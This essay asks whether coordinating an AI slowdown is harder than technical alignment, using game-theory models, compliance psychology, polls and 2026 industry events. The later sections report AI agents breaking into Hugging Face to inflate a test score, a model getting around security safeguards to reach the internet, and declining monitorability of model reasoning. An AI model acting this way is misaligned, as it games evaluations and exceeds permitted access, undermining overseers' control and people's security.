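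Miles was impatient with researchers who overlook this. He asked whether they were counting on being at the keyboard when someone builds artificial general intelligence. If not, the effect of their work depends on other people understanding it, and he was baffled that they put so little effort into writing clearly.

Restraint is closer to a weakest-link good. If four companies stop and the fifth builds the dangerous system anyway, the four have not prevented the disaster. They may have delayed it, however, so the dyke comparison is too strict. If the fifth company is three years behind the others, their halt delays the system by three years. Grace argued that even one year could matter a great deal, because safety research continues, relations between countries change, and public opinion can move quickly, as it did in February 2020 when Covid was spreading. The delay from partial restraint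 is roughly the leaders' head start over the most reckless developer still running, which could be long or very short.

Hirshleifer also compared how much people contribute voluntarily in each case. They fall further short of what would be best for the group when the good is a best shot than when it is a sum, because each can hope that someone else will provide it. They fall less far short when it is a weakest link, because anyone who contributes too little may suffer the harm himself. This is mildly encouraging about restraint, but it applies only to developers who believe the danger is real.

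### Could one careful developer protect everyone?

Safety might still be a best-shot good, because the first developer to build a safe and very powerful AI could use it to stop others from building dangerous ones. Miles tended to think of a properly aligned artificial general intelligence as "a straightforward win condition", though he had not considered the view very deeply. He also allowed that someone might solve alignment on a whiteboard but that politics might keep anyone from using the solution in time. Another LessWrong user, Noosphere89, thought such a failure fairly plausible. He expected to find simple tricks for aligning AI systems but saw no reason to expect one for making governments competent at regulating them.

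The reply works only if somebody finds an alignment method in time, is ahead of every careless rival, and turns that lead into lasting protection for everyone. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of success and the steps are independent, the plan has a 34 per cent chance.

The two steps may not be independent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Reshaping the AI Industry* argued that anyone able to solve the hard parts of alignment would also be far ahead at building powerful AI, because the two problems are so closely related. Careless developers would then win the race mainly if nobody had solved alignment. If that is right, achieving the first step also achieves the second, and the plan's chance of success rises to 49 per cent. But people who know how to build a powerful system may not own the computers needed to build it. A small group of theorists would still have to persuade a rich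 company or a government to adopt their idea.

Solving the problem alone also requires persuasion at the last step. A developer that uses its AI to prevent everyone else from building one has to get rivals and foreign governments to accept the arrangement or make them unable to resist it. The developer would have much more leverage than any campaigner has today, but it would still have to deal with all the people it had hoped to avoid, possibly by force.

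A careful developer should not necessarily hurry, either. Grace built a spreadsheet model in which two rivals each divide their effort between safety and speed, and each one's safety work partly helps the other. In one of her examples, an unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts nothing into safety, and a mediocre future is slightly more likely to turn out terrible if the rival wins. Putting everything into safety lowers the careful side's chance of winning from 50 per cent to zero. In the model it should still do only safety work, though most people would say it should race. Half of what it learns carries over to the rival, and a win by a rival that is halfway to safe is better than an even chance of winning with no safety work.

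Grace thought the model probably wasn't very good. But its result supports a way of working alone that involves no race, in which researchers work on safety and give their findings away. That result depends heavily on how much of the safety work the rival uses, and the case for this approach fails if the rival uses none.

### Two standards of ambition

Grace described the field's stricter standard for political plans as a "can't do attitude" and compared it to that of a friend who does not want to go to the beach. The friend says that there is a package to wait for and that it might be windy, and by the time someone has dealt with those problems, it is nearly time for dinner. She wrote that if people had treated technical safety that way, the field would not exist, because Eliezer Yudkowsky would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

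She suspected that discomfort was one cause. Trying to slow AI down means interfering with someone else's project, which feels hostile and seems to need a stronger justification than working on one's own. This is similar to the feeling in a group project, except that here the others are already working hard on something the pupil wants them to stop.

Grace thought another cause was that people pictured coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every country would constantly be tempted to break. She pointed out that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because almost nobody would gain by eating it. Hardly anybody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them prettier, because it would look odd. Scientists in most countries do not clone humans. If a technology is likely to kill its makers, spreading accurate information about it might be most of the coordination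 needed.

She also objected to how people used "we". A safety researcher who says "we can't slow AI down without losing our friends in the companies" is thinking about what the safety community can do. But billions of people outside that community also have something at stake, and some of them have no friends in AI companies to lose. Grace guessed that convincing the ten most relevant company leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence.

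Her charge of inconsistency is fair, but it does not show that coordination is feasible, since a consistent pessimist could think both projects hopeless. Miles also gave a respectable reason for treating them differently. A failed campaign can leave things worse than before, whereas a failed proof usually wastes only the time spent on it. Grace partly answered this by arguing that slowing something down takes much less skill than steering it, so even clumsy regulation tends to slow an industry. That holds for AI development as a whole, but it does not address Scott Alexander's worry that clumsy pressure would slow the careful companies most.

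Technical work can backfire too. Miles called more alignment research a fairly robust good but conceded that telling AI companies about the danger might not be, because it is hard to tell people that a technology is dangerous without also telling them that it is possible and very powerful.

### A game about building

The comparison with sand holds only if building AI is bad for the builder. Grace used a simple game to test when it is. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and a player who builds loses 1 unit. If either builds, there is some chance of doom, in which case both lose 10. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes 10 from the other.

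If neither player builds, both get 0. If both build at a 50 per cent chance of doom, each loses 1 for building and an average of 5 to doom, for a total of −6. A lone builder also loses 1 for building and an average of 5 to doom, but gains an average of 5 from the other player, for a total of −1. The player who abstained gets −10, because they lose everything to either doom or the rival.

Each player does best by copying the other. If the other abstains, abstaining yields 0 and building yields −1. If the other builds, building yields −6 and abstaining yields −10. The outcomes where both build and where both abstain are therefore stable, because neither player gains by changing course alone, but both players prefer the one where nobody builds.

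Grace stopped at about this point, but the argument can be extended using her payoffs. Let b be the probability that the other player builds. Abstaining then yields −10b on average, and building yields −6b − 1(1 − b), or −1 − 5b. Abstaining is better when −10b > −1 − 5b, which means b < 0.2. A player who thinks there is even a one-in-four chance that the rival will build should therefore build too, despite believing that building has a 50% chance of causing extinction.

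For any other probability of doom p, a lone builder gets 9 − 20p, and two builders get −1 − 10p each. The same comparison then gives

b < 2 − 0.9/p.

Both players abstaining is stable if p is at least 45 per cent, because 9 − 20p is then zero or less. Both players building is stable if p is at most 90 per cent, because −1 − 10p is then no worse than −10. Between those two values, the players can settle on either outcome.

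| Chance of doom | Lone builder gets | Each of two builders gets | Abstain if the rival's chance of building is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | −2 | never abstain |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | 20% |
| 60% | −3 | −7 | 50% |
| 75% | −6 | −8.5 | 80% |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | always abstain |

The middle rows are the most interesting for an advocate, because a small rise in a player's estimate of doom, from 50 to 60 per cent, raises the amount of distrust the player can tolerate from 20 per cent to 50. Advocates can also work on the distrust directly, for example by promoting inspections that let each side see what the other is doing. A player who already puts the chance of doom at 60 per cent needs a reason to believe that his rival will hold back, rather than more warnings about the danger.

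More rivals make this harder, as with the dyke. Suppose there are five, and if any one of them builds, the effect is the same as when the single rival built. At a 50 per cent chance of doom, the chance that at least one builds must stay below 20 per cent, so each must be less than about 4.4 per cent likely to build.

At a 10 per cent chance of doom, a selfish player builds regardless of what the rival does, so trust makes no difference, but penalties can. At 30 per cent, a lone builder gains 3, so it is not stable for both players to hold back. If a law lowers the payoff from building by 5, a lone builder gets −2, and each player should abstain as long as the rival's chance of building is below two-thirds. A lobbyist could therefore change what players do without changing their minds about extinction.

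All these thresholds depend on invented numbers, as Grace said, especially the harm assigned to doom. Few people would say that human extinction is only ten times as bad as the cost of building an AI. If the harm is 100 instead of 10 and everything else stays the same, holding back becomes stable at an 8 per cent chance of doom instead of 45 per cent. At a 50 per cent chance, a player should abstain unless the rival is more than 92 per cent likely to build.

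Grace's game also assumes that a second builder adds no danger. If each builder adds a separate risk of doom, and doom is a loss of 100, then each player should abstain when that risk is above about 9 per cent, even if certain that the other will build. A player who believes this is not in a race, so much of persuasion would consist of getting players to see how much they themselves stand to lose.

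In this game, a partial safety method helps when developers are already racing but can do harm when they are not. Suppose both players are holding back at a 60 per cent chance of doom, and researchers find a method that reduces it to 40 per cent. A lone builder now gains 1, so holding back is no longer stable. Both players build, and each ends up with −5 instead of 0. If both had been building from the start, the same method would have improved their result from −7 to −5. The harm is greater here than it would be in reality, because the players gain nothing from a safe AI except each other's property, whereas a real safe AI might cure diseases.

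## Do people overestimate how hard it is to bring others along?

In Katja Grace's game, a player who is too pessimistic about the rival builds a dangerous AI when both sides could have held back. In the group-project analogy, a pupil who expects her classmates to refuse never asks them. Psychologists have tested such guesses about other people by having participants write down how they expect others to respond to a request, and then make the request.

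### Asking strangers for favours

Frank Flynn of Stanford's business school and Vanessa Lake, then a doctoral student at Columbia, published the first of these experiments in *If you need help, just ask* (2008). Participants asked strangers on a campus to lend them a phone, help with a questionnaire, or walk with them to the gym. They underestimated how likely people were to agree by as much as half. Rigoglioso (2008), in an article for the business school, described a further test with volunteers raising money for a leukaemia charity. The volunteers expected to approach 50 per cent more people than they needed to, and they underestimated the average donation by $17.

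Lake, who now publishes as Vanessa Bohns, has built a research programme on this finding. By the time of her review *(Mis)Understanding Our Influence Over Others*, participants had approached more than 14,000 strangers and underestimated compliance by 48 per cent on average. Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, found that people also underestimate how readily others would let someone search their belongings. The error persisted in a more representative sample and when participants could earn money for accurate predictions.

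In one replication, reported in *For a Dollar, Would You…?*, Bohns, Newark and Xu (2016) had participants collect three completed questionnaires from strangers. On average, participants expected to ask 10.4 people but needed to ask only 4.3, so they expected roughly 29 per cent of people to agree when about 71 per cent did. At those rates, the able pupil with three classmates would expect one helper and get two. On her 20-hour report, one helper would save her 40 minutes and two would save her four hours.

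Bohns argues that askers make this error because they are preoccupied with their own embarrassment and overlook that people say yes partly to avoid the awkwardness of refusing. The 2016 experiment supports the part about embarrassment. Half the askers offered strangers a $1 coin, and they expected to approach 6.7 people, while the other half expected to approach 10.4. The coin didn't change how many people they actually had to approach, which was still 4.3. In a later study with imagined requests, Bohns and colleagues found that offering money made asking less uncomfortable, which let people see how small the request was.

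Grace suspected that discomfort made the field pessimistic about slowing AI down. The coin experiment shows that discomfort can make people more pessimistic, at least when the request is to fill out a questionnaire.

But a yes given to avoid embarrassment may not mean much. Bohns and her colleagues also had participants ask strangers to write the word "pickle" in what looked like a library book. Participants expected to ask an average of 11.5 people to get three to do it, but needed to ask only 5.8. In an earlier version of the experiment, many people protested that they were uncomfortable and then did it anyway. A congressional aide who nods along in a meeting about AI may be doing something similar, and he could still advise his senator to vote the other way.

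Zhao and Epley offer a kinder explanation in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped*. People tend to assume that others act from self-interest, so they may underestimate how much others want to help. The difference matters to a campaign because goodwill can last for months, while the awkwardness of refusing ends when the visitor leaves. Both probably play a part, though goodwill alone does not easily explain why so many people would deface a library book when asked.

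### When the asker is too hopeful

People underestimate how many strangers will agree to a request made in person, but overestimate how many will agree by email. In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 participants each asked ten strangers to fill in a personality questionnaire, some face to face and some by email. Those who asked in person predicted 5.1 yeses and got 7.2, while those who emailed predicted 5.5 and got 0.2. In a second experiment, the recipients had already signed up for a paid questionnaire and were asked to do some unpaid proofreading as well. The predictions were closer but still too high, at 4.1 yeses out of seven against an actual 2.4. Askers knew that an email was easier to refuse, but didn't realize how much less a stranger would trust them over email.

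Much advocacy consists of essays, open letters and messages to strangers. If the email result carries over, people who rely on these will tend to overestimate their effect, and people who dread meeting an official will tend to underestimate what the meeting could achieve.

Even face to face, people sometimes predict accurately how often others will agree to a request. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (Newark, Flynn and Bohns, 2014), 19 Stanford students asked 285 strangers to fill in a one-page questionnaire. They predicted that 34 per cent would agree, and 33 per cent did. The students then asked everyone to post a letter on their way past the post office. They expected 18 per cent of those who had refused the questionnaire to agree, but 43 per cent did. The sample is small, but an advocate who gives up on an official after one refusal could also be underestimating the chance that the official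 would agree to a second request.

People who study influence professionally tend to be too optimistic about how well it works. Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed five studies in which 640 behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments. They did no better than simple rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect", and often did worse, partly because they overestimated the interventions' effects. Their task was closer to designing a campaign to change how thousands of people behave than to guessing whether the next passer-by will stop, so a campaigner has some reason to doubt her confidence in her own plan.

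Bohns and Flynn (2013) reviewed the evidence on both sides in *Underestimating Our Influence over Others at Work* and gave several reasons to expect people to be overconfident about their influence. People like to feel in control, and will even believe they can affect a coin toss. They also overestimate how much others share their views, so they expect laying out the facts to be enough. Holly Elmore's astonishment at how many people misunderstood her simple message about Meta looks like an example. Bohns and Flynn concluded that underestimation fits the data better, but only a handful of studies had tested the question directly, and several of those were their own. They thought the error might shrink or reverse depending on the culture, the means of persuasion and how much influence a person really has.

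### After they say yes

A classmate who agrees to help may still do very little. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies of "social loafing" in 1993 and found that people generally put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. In 2012, Bradley Staats, Katherine Milkman and Craig Fox studied laboratory teams and a software company's records, and found that as teams grew, people increasingly underestimated how many hours of labour a project would take, apparently because they thought about the extra workers but not the extra coordination.

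So an able pupil may underestimate how likely her classmates are to join her and overestimate how much they will get done once they have. If she makes both mistakes, they partly cancel, and she could reach the right decision by luck.

However, how much people loaf depends heavily on the task. They loaf less when others can see what each person contributed and when the work matters to them. They also tend not to loaf when they expect their partners to do badly, which is roughly the able pupil's situation and may be why she ends up doing everything. Loafing is especially likely on a school report with one shared mark. It should be less common in a campaign against a danger that its members believe could kill them, and it isn't a problem when the campaign needs only a signature from someone.

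### How much support is already there

An advocate's task also depends on how many people already agree. The best evidence that people misjudge this comes from research on climate policy. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to estimate what share of the country supported various policies, and compared the answers with national polls that used the same wording. Actual support for a tax on fossil fuel companies, with the money returned through tax breaks, was 67 per cent, and the average guess was 37 per cent. For building wind and solar power on public land, the figures were 80 and 43 per cent. Democrats, Republicans and independents all guessed too low. Sparkman and colleagues also cite a study in which many congressional staff underestimated support for limits on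 carbon pollution in their own districts.

People in other countries make the same error. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 that 69 per cent of people in a survey of 125 countries would give 1 per cent of their income to fight climate change, but on average respondents guessed that only 43 per cent of their compatriots would. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (Geiger, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller gaps from a survey that asked 3,653 people in 11 countries how many of their fellow citizens believed that humans cause climate change. The gaps ranged from at least 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

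Part of this underestimation may have little to do with climate. As Geiger and colleagues note, people generally overestimate small proportions and underestimate large ones, so they would probably underestimate support for any popular opinion. But this tendency cannot explain the whole American result. Someone who knew that 67 per cent supported a tax and adjusted the figure towards 50 would still guess more than half, and the average guess was well under half.

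These errors could reinforce themselves, because people who think they are in a minority keep quiet, and their silence makes the minority look even smaller. MIRI's claim that many people in other organisations share its views only in private would fit this pattern. Correcting the error does surprisingly little, though. Geiger and colleagues told some participants the true level of agreement in their country and compared them with others who weren't told. Those who believed in climate change became very slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but the effect was too small to distinguish from zero with confidence. The information had little or no effect on their willingness to change how they lived or on how much priority they wanted governments to give the problem.

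Polls have found that the public is wary of AI and would like developers to slow down. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI development down, and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64 per cent of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Both sponsors want stricter rules, and few respondents have thought about such questions for long. But the public mood had not improved by spring 2026, when Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* described an NBC News poll in which voters felt, on balance, more negative about AI than about ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency.

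Transformer argued that public frustration with AI was more widespread than the safety community seemed to realise. The climate research makes that plausible, but it is still an impression. Researchers could test it by asking AI researchers and policy staff to guess the poll results, as Sparkman's team did with the public.

People who work on AI risk might well misjudge public opinion in both directions. According to the same article, a 2025 poll by Seismic found that existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. If people overestimate small proportions and assume that others think as they do, those who work on AI risk could easily overestimate how many people share their main reason for wanting a slowdown, while underestimating how many people want one. They would then campaign for a popular policy by citing a risk that ranks low among the public's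 worries.

Agreeing with a pollster also doesn't commit anyone to act. When the group Stop the AI Race marched on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. The organisers asked for a Saturday afternoon of people's time, which is more than Bohns's participants ever asked for but much less than any campaigner asks of an AI company.

### From a questionnaire to a pause

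Filling in a questionnaire takes a stranger a few minutes, whereas a company that pauses could lose its lead and a great deal of money. Executives also turn down requests as part of their job, and the awkwardness of refusing will hardly sway a board of directors. It may sway a legislator, but the company's lobbyist can ask in person too, and in the experiments nobody was urging the stranger to refuse.

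The askers on campus needed only three people out of thousands, so they could also replace anyone who said no. An advocate who needs five particular companies to stop can't replace one that refuses. Suppose, generously, that each company is as likely to agree as the strangers were, and that they decide independently. The chance that all five agree is then 0.71⁵, or 18 per cent. An advocate as pessimistic as the askers would put it at 0.29⁵, or 0.2 per cent. Her estimate would be too low by a factor of almost ninety, but she would still be right that the plan will probably fail.

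The experiments are better evidence about the early stages of advocacy, where requests are smaller and a refusal matters less. Asking a colleague to sign a letter, or an acquaintance for an introduction to an official, is much closer to the situation Bohns studied. A researcher making such a request should probably assume her chances are better than they feel, ask in person, and ask again after a refusal. The error also extends beyond trivial favours, since donors in the fundraising study gave up to $1,000 and sometimes more.

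These experiments do not show that asking is easier than working alone, because they did not measure how hard the work would have been for one person. The able pupil can be far too pessimistic about her classmates and still be right to write a short report herself. She can also misjudge how hard the work would be for her alone. Bohns and Flynn list cognitive skill among the things that people tend to overrate in themselves, and a researcher who overrates hers will lean towards solitary work even if she judges everyone else correctly. Psychologists cannot check her estimate of how much work the alignment problem will take as easily as they can check a guess about strangers, because nobody has solved the problem yet.

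## Has getting others to slow down proved harder than the technical work?

The only way to compare coordination with the technical work is by how far each has got. Coordination had little record to judge until the second half of 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace and two of the companies halted some of their own work.

### Why don't the leaders just agree?

A few months earlier, in *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) had questioned the common belief that coordination is close to hopeless. She named four people who say AI is a huge risk to humanity but keep building it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She asked whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if they talked it over and decided they wanted one. China's leader would have to take part too, and she asked whether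 the obstacle was that none of them could contact him. She did not think the four were trying their hardest, though one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances.

One reader replied that most of these men depend on others for their power. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their positions only as long as their companies keep advancing AI. Musk owns more of his companies, but he still needs investors who expect growth. The reader also offered two less flattering explanations. People who reach such positions tend to be devoted to progress, which makes it hard for them to notice when it is against their interests. Or these men may not believe their own warnings, which investors take mainly as a sign that the product is powerful.

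Another reader suggested that the companies might prefer a gamble to a shared success. Suppose two companies can either take half the world's resources each for certain, or race, which gives each a 49 per cent chance of getting everything and leaves a 2 per cent chance that everyone loses everything. A company that values resources in proportion to their amount should share, because half is slightly better than a 49 per cent chance of the whole. But if it cares about winning, and so values the whole four times as much as half, racing is worth almost twice as much as sharing. It should then race whenever the chance of disaster is below 50 per cent. Inspections, which help distrustful players in Grace's 2022 game, would not stop such a company, because it would race even against a rival it trusted.

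A third reader thought leaders would pause only if they became frightened themselves, and hoped Claude Mythos, a new Anthropic model, might frighten them a little. Events soon tested that idea and, to some extent, the one about investors.

### From a break-in to a slower pace

The year had started badly for coordination. In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors.

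Then, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

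Employees of frontier AI companies were organising too, and by 28 July, 1,134 of them had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier", nearly a quarter of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared AI systems that rapidly improve AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people must coordinate a slowdown to survive.

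Pacing is a smaller request than a halt. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi quoted Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Zvi thought most signatories wanted AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents did, and feared only much faster progress. This may help explain why so many people inside the companies could sign.

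On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators.

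The people Grace had named could agree quickly on a general aim, but they meant different things by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would do little about one of Amodei's two main worries, that companies now use AI internally to build the next AI.

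Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of AI governance. Alberto concluded that a slowdown would not happen.

By the end of September, Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The United States and China had also agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

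OpenAI paused again in September, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* traced the pause to an internal model that had got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

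Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them.

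### How much slowing is that?

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. The six-week delay was about a ninth of a year, and it probably set progress back by less than six weeks because smaller experiments continued.

The time lost to the 14-day wait is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often new models appear. If Anthropic trained one every six months, and all its progress depended on using the newest one, the wait would lengthen each cycle by about 8 per cent. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, which on the same assumptions would lengthen each cycle by between a third and a half. Both estimates are upper limits, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait.

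China limits what American companies can achieve on their own. Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If American companies stopped and Chinese companies kept up their present speed, the Chinese companies would catch up within a year, so gaining two extra years would require China to slow down too, willingly or not. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping American export controls in place. These aims are in tension, because the *Global Times* has complained about just such technological barriers. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was less worried, because he thought the lead was larger than Amodei's estimate and doubted that China would push the frontier far on its own.

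Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. It accepted that some delay was real, because Anthropic had disclosed it to investors in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the company had released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

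Embedded evaluators should eventually help with this, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But Zvi reported in December that companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, in order to protect trade secrets. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised a more basic objection. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his first essay, and Karpf did not think an industry in that position should regulate itself. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who is so slow that he needs a whole day to greet another tree. Even so, Amodei now says that voluntary measures are not enough and wants a law.

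OpenAI's plan relies more on agreement between companies. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published hours after Amodei's second essay. As Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

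Even companies willing to slow down may not be free to agree to do so, because competitors who jointly decide to produce less can break antitrust laws. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a fuller Chinese version of the article on the two companies' plans, reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. It also reports that the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips used to train AI models, did not agree that the industry needed to slow down.

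The fear that investors would punish restraint has not come true so far. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence because funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day, and six weeks is a small sacrifice. The article in Chinese also cites Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, who thought a slowdown might help the companies financially because each new model costs more than the last. If he is right, investors may be less of an obstacle than Grace's reader supposed, and a company's willingness to slow down would be poor evidence that it sincerely fears disaster.

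### Accidents and advocates

Advocates had been asking for a slowdown since 2023, but most of these steps came soon after something went wrong.

| When in 2026 | What happened | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses some training | Its agents break into Hugging Face |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit evaluators | The break-in, the employees' letter and faster AI-built progress |
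| September | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | A model reaches the internet without permission |
| September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord | Company heads call for a slower pace |
| November | Anthropic delays its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's two pauses are the clearest cases. The company paused both times because its own systems had failed, and it might well have done so without pressure from campaigners.

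Events also did much to change Amodei's mind. In September he said he had changed it because AI was now speeding up AI development and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the whole internet. The 2023 campaign for a pause did not persuade him. He still thought that pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

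The break-in cannot explain everything, though. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that by June, a month before the break-in, Anthropic had already pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. Amodei admitted that the break-in was easy to dismiss, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. People who had spent years warning about uncontrolled AI had at least given others a reason not to dismiss it. Amodei also took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from the employees' letter, which he linked to, and the letter may have given him some of his confidence that his staff and his rivals' staff would support him.

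In 2023 campaigners had a famous letter and favourable polls but no serious accident, and no leading company paused. In 2026 they could also point to accidents, and two companies paused. This suggests that accidents mattered a great deal, but AI had also become far more capable, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody can observe what would have happened after the break-in if no one had ever campaigned about AI risk.

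According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, posted after the break-in, the incident had changed the mood among researchers, who had sounded optimistic only weeks earlier. The paper recommends working out a detailed plan for a slowdown in advance, so that a frightened government would have something sensible to adopt.

The post is mostly a conversation with antra, a contributor to a group called Anima Labs, who thought such plans would do harm. Antra argued that the reward for cheating on a pause is enormous because AI is useful even in secret, whereas nuclear weapons have little everyday use and deter only if others know about them. Antra also expected regulation to scatter research into a black market, and professional politicians to reshape any careful plan to suit themselves in a crisis. Even if there were a 50 per cent chance of good rules, antra saw an equal chance of bad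 ones that would permanently damage the prospects for alignment. The conversation left the author more wary of a pause.

Some of this is persuasive, especially the point about politicians in a crisis. But antra expected limits on training to hold for at most three or four years, and probably less, before somebody cheated. Three years would be more than Amodei asked for. The argument about cheating is therefore a strong objection to a plan that needs an indefinite halt, but a much weaker one to a plan that needs a year or two. The argument about bad rules applies to both plans, and is a version of Robert Miles's worry that advocacy can easily make things worse.

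### What the technical work has delivered

Technical researchers have had more time than advocates, and they have produced work that people use. Zvi, who is far more pessimistic than Amodei about what comes next, accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. Companies also report better security. Anthropic says it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the models harder to steal.

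The methods are much less certain to work on more capable systems. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

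Monitoring means checking what a model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI conceded in November that its models had become harder to monitor as they grew more capable. That is more troubling than slow progress would be, because a method that improves slowly will eventually work if the models stay the same, but here each new model makes the existing method less useful.

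Amodei is more hopeful. He described current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, and compared alignment work on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. If he is right, technical progress could speed up now that researchers have something worth studying. Much of the earlier work would also have been premature, which may be one reason it has produced less than people hoped. He believes that safe AI is possible and promises to stop if he changes his mind. Zvi complained that Amodei didn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong.

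Researchers disagree about what the summer's hacking incidents showed. Amodei saw a dangerous level of misalignment that would become catastrophic in more capable agents. Someone who posts as vogel, quoted in *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, mainly blamed the tests. People with a weakness for drink can stay out of bars, vogel wrote, but these tests lock the model in a liquor store and then call it a violent drunk. In ordinary use, the same models seemed to avoid such behaviour. Both views may be partly right, but a mature science could determine which better explains the incidents, and what to fix depends heavily on the answer.

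The shortfall may come from neglect as much as from difficulty. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, puts spending on making AI more capable at roughly 100 times spending on alignment. If that is even close, nobody knows how hard the technical problem would be for a field as serious as the Apollo programme, which is Dickens's comparison. Grace could make the same argument about coordination, which had hardly any serious support from company leaders before the summer of 2026.

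Over that year, coordination made more surprising progress than the technical work. In January Amodei thought a substantial slowdown was untenable, and by November he had delayed his own next model to gain time. Both efforts still fall far short of what is needed. No law or treaty requires the leading companies to slow down, and companies still can't show that they could control a superintelligence.

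Neither the technical work nor coordination has proved easy, so the record does not support the group-project feeling that the technical half is the easy one. Pachocki, who runs research at a leading AI company and knows the technical options as well as anyone, asked for a slowdown because the technical work was behind. On coordination, the companies have so far made the least demanding concessions, and the President of the United States has refused a more demanding one.

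### Do inventions change more than campaigns do?

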